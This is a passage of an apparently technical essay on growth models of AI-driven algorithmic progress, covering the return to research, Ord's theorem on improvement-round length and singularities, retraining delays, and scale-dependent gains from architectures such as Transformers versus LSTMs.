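The second version of the model also assumes that AI researchers are no better than humans at learning from small experiments. If they learned to predict the results of a full-scale run from much smaller ones, each unit of compute would yield more useful experiments. This could ease the bottleneck even if labour and experiments are strong complements. Data from before 2025, when the companies' researchers were almost all human, cannot show how much AI would improve such predictions.

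### When AI does only part of the research

The standard derivation assumes that AI can do all the research, but Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration also applies while people still do some of it. In their baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort.

Let m be the percentage rise in total research effort that results from a 1 percent rise in A. In the notation used above, a 1 percent rise in A changes the speed of progress, dA/dt, by 1 − β percent directly and by another λm percent through the additional effort. The growth rate rises if the total is more than 1 percent:

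(1 − β) + λm > 1, which is the same as r × m > 1

If AI does all the research and labour is the only input, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so m = 1 and the condition is again r > 1. If AI helps with only a few tasks, m is lower. If better algorithms make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, m could be above 1, and growth could accelerate even with r below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate m by splitting it into two steps, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one extra point corresponds to roughly 15 percent more efficiency.

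Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. With r = 1, research effort must rise at least as fast as efficiency for growth to accelerate. This requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

Their estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09^16 ≈ 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

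Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high because people were judging their own productivity. Research effort also includes compute, so an engineer's productivity counts for only part of it. Correcting for either would lower the 9 percent and strengthen the conclusion that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

But 9 percent is an average over a period when the value of AI to researchers was rising. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

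The 15 percent threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r. One recent estimate they cite, which covers all stages of training, puts the growth in efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But they calculate r with the simple method that gave a value three times too high for Stockfish. If their r is also three times too high, the threshold should be around 50 percent instead of 15.

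In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They regard the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. So far, the framework is more useful than the numbers because it shows that companies would have to measure how much more research gets done when a slightly better model replaces the previous one.

More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that help produce still more capable AI. In the extended model, the contributions of the research and spending loops add up. If the research loop contributes 0.7 and the spending loops contribute 0.4, the total of 1.1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although neither would be enough alone. The spending loops are slower, so they matter less for a takeoff within months.

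### What A leaves out

In the derivation, A measures how little computation it takes to train a model, and it also determines how many AI researchers a fixed supply of chips can run. But these can change separately. Suppose a new network architecture halves the computation needed to train a model but not the computation needed to run it. A doubles, but the number of AI researchers stays the same. A design that only reduced the computation needed to run models would increase the number of AI researchers without changing A. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two kinds of efficiency separately in an appendix, where each can speed up progress in the other.

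A also represents a better researcher as several ordinary ones. The old disagreement about speed and intelligence applies here. If a new design could find ideas that no number of copies of the old one would find, the gain in A would understate its effect on research. Some gains also depend on how much computation a model is trained with, so no single value of A is correct for all models.

The chess data contain one major change of architecture, in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and measured efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues allowed for it by including random jumps in their model. When they tested the model's predictions on the last fifth of the data, they deliberately kept the 2020 jump in the part used for fitting. Otherwise, the comparison would have depended mostly on how well each version of the model happened to allow for a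 kind of jump absent from the fitting data. The model can allow for sudden advances, but it cannot predict when a new architecture will arrive or how much it will help.

Architecture could also change λ and β. All the estimates of λ are based on human researchers, who have to read each other's papers and attend meetings. The single large machine that Solomonoff imagined would not need to do either. If such a design raised λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and left β at 0.5, the time to infinity in the earlier example would fall from 15 years to about 4, with the first doubling still taking one year.

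## How does the length of each improvement round limit takeoff speed?

In the growth equations, a gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, but in practice a better pretraining method doesn't help until a company has trained a model with it, which takes months. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, adds this delay to the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and chain reactions. He finds that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

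### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Ord starts without rounds. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. To find out whether it is also singular, he adds up the time that each small gain takes, all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

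If this total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. For powers of A, the two conditions coincide.

The equation dA/dt = A log A meets only the condition for super-exponential growth. The growth rate of A is log A, which eventually exceeds any number. With natural logarithms, this growth rate is also the speed at which log A rises, so log A rises at a speed equal to its own value. It therefore grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 years if time is in years. Each doubling of log A squares A, so A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in steps of about eight months. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these equal steps, so A remains finite at all times.

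With dA/dt = A², each squaring of A takes less time than the last. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.25 years, going from 4 to 16 takes 0.19 years, and going from 16 to 256 takes 0.06 years. Starting from 2, A reaches infinity in half a year.

Growth proportional to A log A could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A. Kurzweil preferred this equation to powers of A above 1 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the conditions for it narrow, since duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth below this rate. He would treat it as a minor case if research were continuous, but when research comes in separate rounds, super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case.

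### The singularity theorem

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, each of which adds some finite gain to A. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if the lengths add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit, and only then. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the lengths add up without limit. Then only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so A is finite on that date, however large the gains are.
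2. Suppose the gains add up to a finite total, such as 20 points. Then A never rises by more than 20 points, however quickly the rounds go by.
3. Suppose the lengths add up to four years and the gains add up without limit. Pick any level of A. Some finite number of rounds is enough to reach it, and those rounds all end within the four years. So A passes every level within four years, which is singular growth.

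Solomonoff's series of ever faster computers meets both conditions. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. For example, suppose rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. The growth is still not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total.

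If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the rounds take about 100.6 years in total while the gains add up without limit, so the growth is singular. But after 13 years and a million rounds, A has risen by only about 14, so the non-singular process would be far more alarming to live through.

A continuous equation obscures the difference between doubling time and generation time, the length of each round, because it lets growth compound infinitely often. If A starts at 1, dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A², then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A doubles more than five times in the fourth round, about once every ten weeks, and faster in later rounds. The doubling time falls towards zero, but A remains finite at every date, so Ord warns against using doubling time as a substitute for generation time.

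### Doubling every round

Suppose A doubles in every round. If every round lasts three months, A grows 16-fold a year, which is fast but only exponential. If each round is 10 percent shorter than the last, the rounds last 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.43 months and so on. These lengths add up to 30 months, so A reaches infinity after two and a half years.

Suppose also that no round can take less than two weeks. The 18th round takes 15 days, and every later round would be shorter than two weeks without this limit. When the 18th round ends, 2.1 years have passed and A has risen about 260,000-fold. After that, each round takes two weeks, so A doubles 26 times a year. The table counts only completed rounds.

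| Time | Three-month rounds | 10% shorter each time | 10% shorter, with a two-week floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 years | 256 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 2.5 years | 1,024 | infinite | 130 million |
| 3 years | 4,096 | – | 1.1 trillion |

A minimum length for each improvement round removes the mathematical singularity but still leaves growth of 67-million-fold a year, so it would give people hardly any extra time to react.

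Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar path. While people do all the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth is super-exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as A nears some ceiling. The fast exponential phase assumes that each round multiplies A by the same factor. With rounds at their minimum length, growth would be linear if each round instead added a fixed amount to A, and would remain super-exponential if the factor kept rising.

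All three columns show the same value after one year, although one leads to infinity and another to steady exponential growth. An observer who timed the rounds could tell whether they were shrinking, because the fourth takes about nine and a half weeks in the shrinking cases instead of thirteen, but not whether their length would later reach a floor. More generally, Ord points out that no measurement over a finite period can establish that growth is singular without strong assumptions about the equation. Monthly growth that rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 can continue in that pattern without A ever becoming infinite, though it may look like the start of a singularity. A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold in the first year.

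### Can training get shorter indefinitely?

The theorem helps explain why the fastest loops are not the most dangerous. Round length doesn't limit an agent that rewrites its scaffold in seconds, but its gains probably shrink and add up to a finite total. In pretraining, new methods might keep adding large gains, but each round takes months. Chip-making rounds take years or decades, so their gains would arrive too late to drive a takeoff within months.

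A fast takeoff through pretraining would therefore need shorter training runs. Ord reports that Eth and Davidson considered a chain of AI systems, each of which adjusts its architecture and training process so that its successor trains and runs slightly faster. If the first round takes three months and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take less than five months, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. Eth and Davidson do not suggest that such a chain could continue forever.

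Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers this question in the most detail. Developers usually use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. When efficiency doubles, they could instead train an equally capable model with half the computation, which would take half the time on the same chips. Each halving of training time therefore uses up one doubling of software efficiency.

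In the note's central case, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times, because one doubling goes toward shortening the training runs. Progress still accelerates, but if the first doubling takes a month, the whole series of doublings takes about 9.2 months instead of 7.7, or 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally larger when progress accelerates faster. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining stretches the series from 2 months to 3.4.

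A simple simulation in the same note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research, with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the available computing power goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months pass before software reaches infinity in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | First doubling, with labour held fixed | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
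|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two calculations disagree because they start from different situations. In the series, developers have been shortening their runs all along as research sped up. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly, while a frontier run still takes one to three months. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs become shorter beforehand or AI can improve a lot without retraining, for instance by running more efficiently or through better post-training (the adjustments developers make after pretraining). The simulation leaves out both of these kinds of improvement, which is a serious omission because both have short rounds and probably matter most when retraining is slow.

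The case for a hard floor on the length of each round is that some steps have to happen in order. Each update to a network's weights starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers could not spread training over enough chips. Testing takes time too, and Liu and colleagues warn that the cost of validating each generation may rise, so a larger gain in one round would not necessarily shorten the next. Data may also take longer to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that above human level, AI will have to produce better data than any that exists, which would slow progress without stopping it.

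However, none of these arguments establishes a minimum of three months. Developers who used a sevenfold efficiency gain for speed could cut a 100-day run to two weeks. Under Forethought's rule that run length halves with every six doublings of software, getting from 100 days to one day would take about 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain, and software might well reach its limit before then.

The length of each improvement round, or generation time, almost certainly has a minimum, which is enough to rule out a true singularity. Takeoff speed depends on that minimum, which is unknown. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

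### A delay inside the growth equation

The same limit appears if we put a delay into the economists' equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* assumes that an idea adds to AI labour only after a deployment time D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest value of A:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. During any stretch of length D, existing systems supply all the labour, so A can rise by only a finite amount. Any fixed delay therefore prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r.

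If r is above 1, growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r every period D. If r is 1.386 and deployment takes three months, A grows from a thousand to a million in about 6.4 months and reaches a trillion in another 6.4. The proof does not cover systems that also have a feedback channel with no delay.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit for a broader model. He measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. He then defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

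R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is the proportional increase in research productivity that one more unit of x could bring. The fraction χ is the share of that increase that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder that unit makes further progress. If a small advance would raise later research productivity by 15 percent after losses and make further research 10 percent harder, R is 15/10, or 1.5.

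Suppose a laboratory gets a small extra advance, ξ, on top of its expected progress. The harder problems arrive at once, but the help arrives only after a delay τ:

dξ/dt = vσ × [Rξ(t − τ) − ξ(t)]

Here v is the speed at which x was already rising. If the extra advance grows as e^(st), then

1 + s/(vσ) = Re^(−sτ)

When s is positive, the left side is greater than 1, so the right side must be too, which requires s to be less than ln(R)/τ. This means an advance can multiply by at most R in each delay period. With R = 1.5 and τ = 0.5 years, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 per year, so the extra advance grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research goes.

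| Pace at which research gets harder (vσ, per year) | Yearly growth of the advance with no delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹-fold | 2.2-fold |
| No limit | no limit | 2.25-fold |

More researchers or chips can move a laboratory down the table, but only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise the limit. With a three-month delay, the limit would be about fivefold a year.

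If x is the logarithm of A, this result matches the delayed growth equation. A unit of x then raises productivity by λ and difficulty by β, so R equals λ/β, the return to research. The limit also applies to the logarithm of A, so a 10 percent lead in efficiency could become a 24 percent lead after one year and a threefold lead after three.

### Fast transitions despite the delay

A six-month delay does not rule out a takeoff shorter than six months. Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with the delay, τ, fixed at six months. He placed human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, on a scale where the current research paradigm reaches its limit at x = 1.

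| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the transition takes less than one delay period, because improvements from the previous six months are still coming into use. Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly. The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys and looks slow given recent progress. The rows are most useful for comparing with each other.

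Sharing between laboratories can matter more than shorter rounds. If three laboratories each have R = 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.2 from each of the other two, the network has R = 1.1, so advances that would fade within a single laboratory grow across the network. In Burtsev's scenarios, closed laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to go from human level to superintelligence, while an open network with a delay of 0.5 years takes 2.8 years, even though it puts less effort into research.

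Amplification ends in all these scenarios because σ rises without limit near the end of the paradigm. The formula is σ = β/(X − x), where X is the level at which the paradigm runs out and Burtsev's β sets how sharply research gets harder. With a realised gain of 6, β = 2, X = 1 and x = 0.8, σ is 10, so R is 6/10 = 0.6 and further advances fade. A new architecture that moved X to 1.4 would raise R to 1.8 and restart amplification.

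Burtsev allows for such a breakthrough, but only as an outside change to X, β or the strength of the feedback. The model has no equation for when a new architecture arrives, how far it moves X, or whether AI systems would find it sooner than human researchers. Architecture could also change the delay τ. A network that could absorb improvements without retraining from scratch would have much shorter rounds, but the modeller also has to supply this delay.

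## Do gains from new architectures fit the growth models?

The growth equations represent all algorithmic progress with one number, A. This works only if an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Capability then depends on A × T, which researchers call effective compute, where T is the computation used to train a model. Doubling A therefore has the same effect on capability as doubling T.

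*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, expresses the assumption as a straight line, capability = k log T + b. A method that raises b saves the same proportion of computation at every size, while one that raises k makes the line steeper, so the saving grows with size. Suppose an old network gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in computation, a new one gains 12, and both score the same at 10¹⁸ operations. With 10²⁰ operations, the new network matches an old one that used 2.5 times as many. With 10²⁴, it matches an old one that used 16 times as many, so no single value of A describes the new network. The paper assumes that all progress comes through b and leaves changes in k for future work.

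The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), makes the same assumption. The paper fits an equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which better algorithms act like a larger network and a larger dataset, and both effects grow exponentially with the date. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At that rate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023.

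Ho and colleagues warned against taking this total literally. They saw no gain of that size in their data, and some older networks are more efficient than the Transformer at small sizes. They also tried equations in which the slope changes over time. These fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the historical data which kind of progress had taken place. Because models grew while algorithms improved, separating the two effects takes an experiment.

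### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

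They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measuring how much more computation the network needed to reach a set loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A better way to represent word order cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the function that neurons apply to their inputs) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it cut it by a factor of 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training update is, made less than 5 percent difference.

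These savings overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 would have saved a factor of 3.55 if their effects multiplied, but together they saved only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test would exaggerate how much of the car's progress came from the engine.

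Next, they trained networks of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable weights) for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The best results for each followed a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = a × T^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for a current Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style one and 0.067 for an LSTM. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much computation for the current Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 18-fold with each halving.

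The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. The curves for the old and new Transformers were nearly parallel, so the later improvements to components saved about the same proportion of computation at every size tested. So did changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

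Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the computation used to train notable models of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between network size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

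The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The largest Transformer in the experiment took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curve to more than 60,000 times as much computation. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The conference listing for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an earlier total of 6,930, twice the current one. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones might have favoured the Transformer more.

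### Do other studies agree?

If the Transformer's gain depends on scale, that would help explain why estimates of it differ so much. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but their equation gives nearly the same answer at every scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, which used larger models than Gundlach's experiment did.

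Sanderson and colleagues also trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test which methods depend on scale. A gain below 1 in the table means the method wasted computation.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token relates to only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
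| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The two attention methods got better with size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but on this measure neither overtook the ordinary network. The gains from the other two methods were supposed to be independent of scale, but they shrank in the larger model. Combined with a faster implementation of attention, these two methods gave a gain of a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. The two model sizes were so close together that the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows that a small test can underestimate or overestimate a method's gains at larger scale.

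Later work has mostly accepted the main claim. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho allows that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of changes, and that most software progress might really be better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the claim may be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

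### What happens to r when compute stops growing

If software alone drives a takeoff, hardware stays fixed, so gains that came from larger training runs would stop. This affects the return to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at 1 by the simple method, using a single growth rate for A. They also report separate rates from Gundlach's work for small models and frontier models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) presents evidence of much faster progress. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it finds that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The table shows what each rate implies if research effort triples every year.

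| Estimate | Growth of A per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one rate for all sizes | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| MIRI, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2.5–3.7 |

With r at 0.4, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 40 percent more productive, rather than 15 percent, for growth to accelerate. With MIRI's figures, the threshold would be 6 percent or less. But those figures measure how efficiently developers can reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is probably easier than going beyond it, especially when a developer can train on a stronger model's answers. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress with data and model size held fixed at about 1.6-fold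 a year, close to the small-scale rate.

The growth rate of A also depends on which older design one compares with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at twofold. The same models therefore give r = 0.44 or r = 0. For a takeoff on fixed hardware, zero is the better answer, because the series involves no new inventions.

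Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model is wrong about past progress, and offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the amount of computation. Better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Under the usual model, capability = A × T, that second improvement would raise capability to 100,000. If T is fixed, better algorithms cannot raise capability above T².

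Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Developers expected to have more computation every year, so they looked for algorithms that would suit larger runs. If hardware stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of existing hardware, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The argument is a reasonable objection to forecasting from the small-scale rate, but Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how much such a search would find.

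Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make a software explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, a takeoff that began after a large increase in hardware might have many improvements left to discover. A discovery is also worth more if it comes late. On Gundlach's extrapolation, a laboratory that first found the Transformer in 2023 would have made a several-hundredfold gain at once, without any new chips. Fixed hardware therefore doesn't rule out a large jump, although we can't infer from past rates of progress whether another one is available.

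### Can small experiments find the next architecture?

AI researchers could run many small experiments on limited hardware. One small experiment would be enough to judge a new design if gains were independent of scale, but it might make a design look useless if the design's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach's fitted curves, extended downwards, cross at very roughly 10¹³ operations. Below that point the LSTM would win, so researchers who tested networks only at that scale would have rejected the Transformer.

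Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers to test an idea at small scale if they expect its gain to be independent of scale, and otherwise to plan a larger test before giving up on it. This is sensible, but it requires researchers to guess whether the gain depends on scale, which is what they want to find out. Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought notes that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so finding the Transformer would take less skill. AI researchers limited to fixed hardware would not have this advantage.

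Researchers can look for such designs with less compute by testing each one at several small sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach's final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips from 2017 and clearly showed that the Transformer's curve was steeper. An AI could run a great many of these tests to produce a list of promising designs. It couldn't reliably forecast from them how well each design would do at full scale, because a modest error in the slope changed the projected gain by a factor of seven or more. Developers would still need some large runs, which supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

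### When AI improves only some of the algorithms

A training run depends on many algorithms, and AI may be much better at improving some than others. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two parts whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, and AI helps improve only A₂. Suppose both start at 2, so each part accounts for half the cost and A = 1.

| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A₂ |
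|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2 | none |

If one part of a process uses half the resources, unlimited progress on that part only doubles overall efficiency. The part that hasn't improved ends up using almost all the resources, as in Thorstad's example of a process whose last tenth never gets faster.

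Before that happens, there can be a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then slows. Suppose a training run requires 100 units, and AI can improve the code responsible for 90 of them. Let β be 0.5, and suppose that each 1 percent gain in overall efficiency makes research on this code 0.8 percent faster. The growth rate of A rises until the 90 units have fallen to 50, making the total 60, and then starts to fall. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore ends when A has risen by only two-thirds, although A continues to grow towards a limit of ten times its starting value.

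A spurt can also end when an algorithm gets nearly as good as it can be. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that controls how a chip carries out calculations. If a kernel already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and might do so again.

Kernels also take little compute to test. An AI can run a new kernel, check that its output is right and time it without training a frontier model. Testing an architecture requires training a network, or several of different sizes if gains depend on scale. AI may therefore make its fastest progress on algorithms with limited room for improvement, and its slowest on architectures, which produced most of the past gain in Gundlach's reconstruction.

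Some evidence suggests that early gains fade. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people could, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could keep finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. This was a single run on one task, and agents have improved quickly since, so the plateau may now be higher. A plateau in this kind of work would not stop takeoff if AI also began to improve the rest of AI development.

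### Narrow and broad abilities

Even if algorithmic progress kept accelerating, AI might not get better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capability into narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad ability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research, so broad ability could lag behind.

For example, suppose A follows the basic growth equation with p = 1.1, narrow ability rises in step with A, and broad ability rises only with ln A. The growth rate of broad ability is then kA^0.1/ln A, which falls until A reaches about 22,000. As A rises from 10 to that level, A's growth rate more than doubles. During this period, people outside the laboratories would see progress slow, even though a self-sustaining acceleration was under way inside.

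Cunningham and colleagues expect an early acceleration to be strongest in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. This could still change the world a great deal. They also note that narrow progress could suddenly become broad, for example if a system used only to improve a benchmark score discovered how to learn new skills from very little data. That would probably require a change in architecture or training method, which their model doesn't include. They leave for future work a model that combines narrow and broad abilities with separate algorithms.

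In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes a similar argument about unlimited efficiency. If A went to infinity, a present-day network would have as much effective compute as it could use. The network would solve many problems, but it might still do badly at work where no algorithm can rate the answers. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can mark, such as calculations with known answers. More computation allows more practice, but it doesn't provide a way to mark a political strategy or a novel.

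An infinite score on one scale can be an ordinary score on another, as with Hutter's measure of intelligence. When the number of tasks between a system's failures becomes infinite, its reliability only reaches 100 percent on that kind of task. Efficiency could also become infinite while general ability levelled off. Ord lists the "algorithmic paradigm" among the possible limits to an explosion too, because the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design with the same computation.

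This argument depends on the design staying the same. With vast amounts of cheap labour, AI researchers could look for new architectures and new ways to judge answers. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The bound helps estimate how much research labour would be available, but not how fast the search for a better design would go.

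### The arrival of a new architecture

Gundlach's exponent α comes closer to connecting design with speed than anything in the basic growth equation, because it is a measurable property of a network and determines how much an increase in computation helps. But researchers can measure it only after someone has invented the network, and the time needed to invent it could matter as much as the gain.

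Suppose efficiency doubles every month during a takeoff, and a new architecture would bring a 30-fold gain at the existing scale. Finding it would put progress about five months ahead. Now suppose one promising candidate in ten works, and each needs a three-month training run to test. Finding one that works would take 30 months on average if they were tested one after another. Testing ten at a time would take three months per batch but need ten times the hardware.

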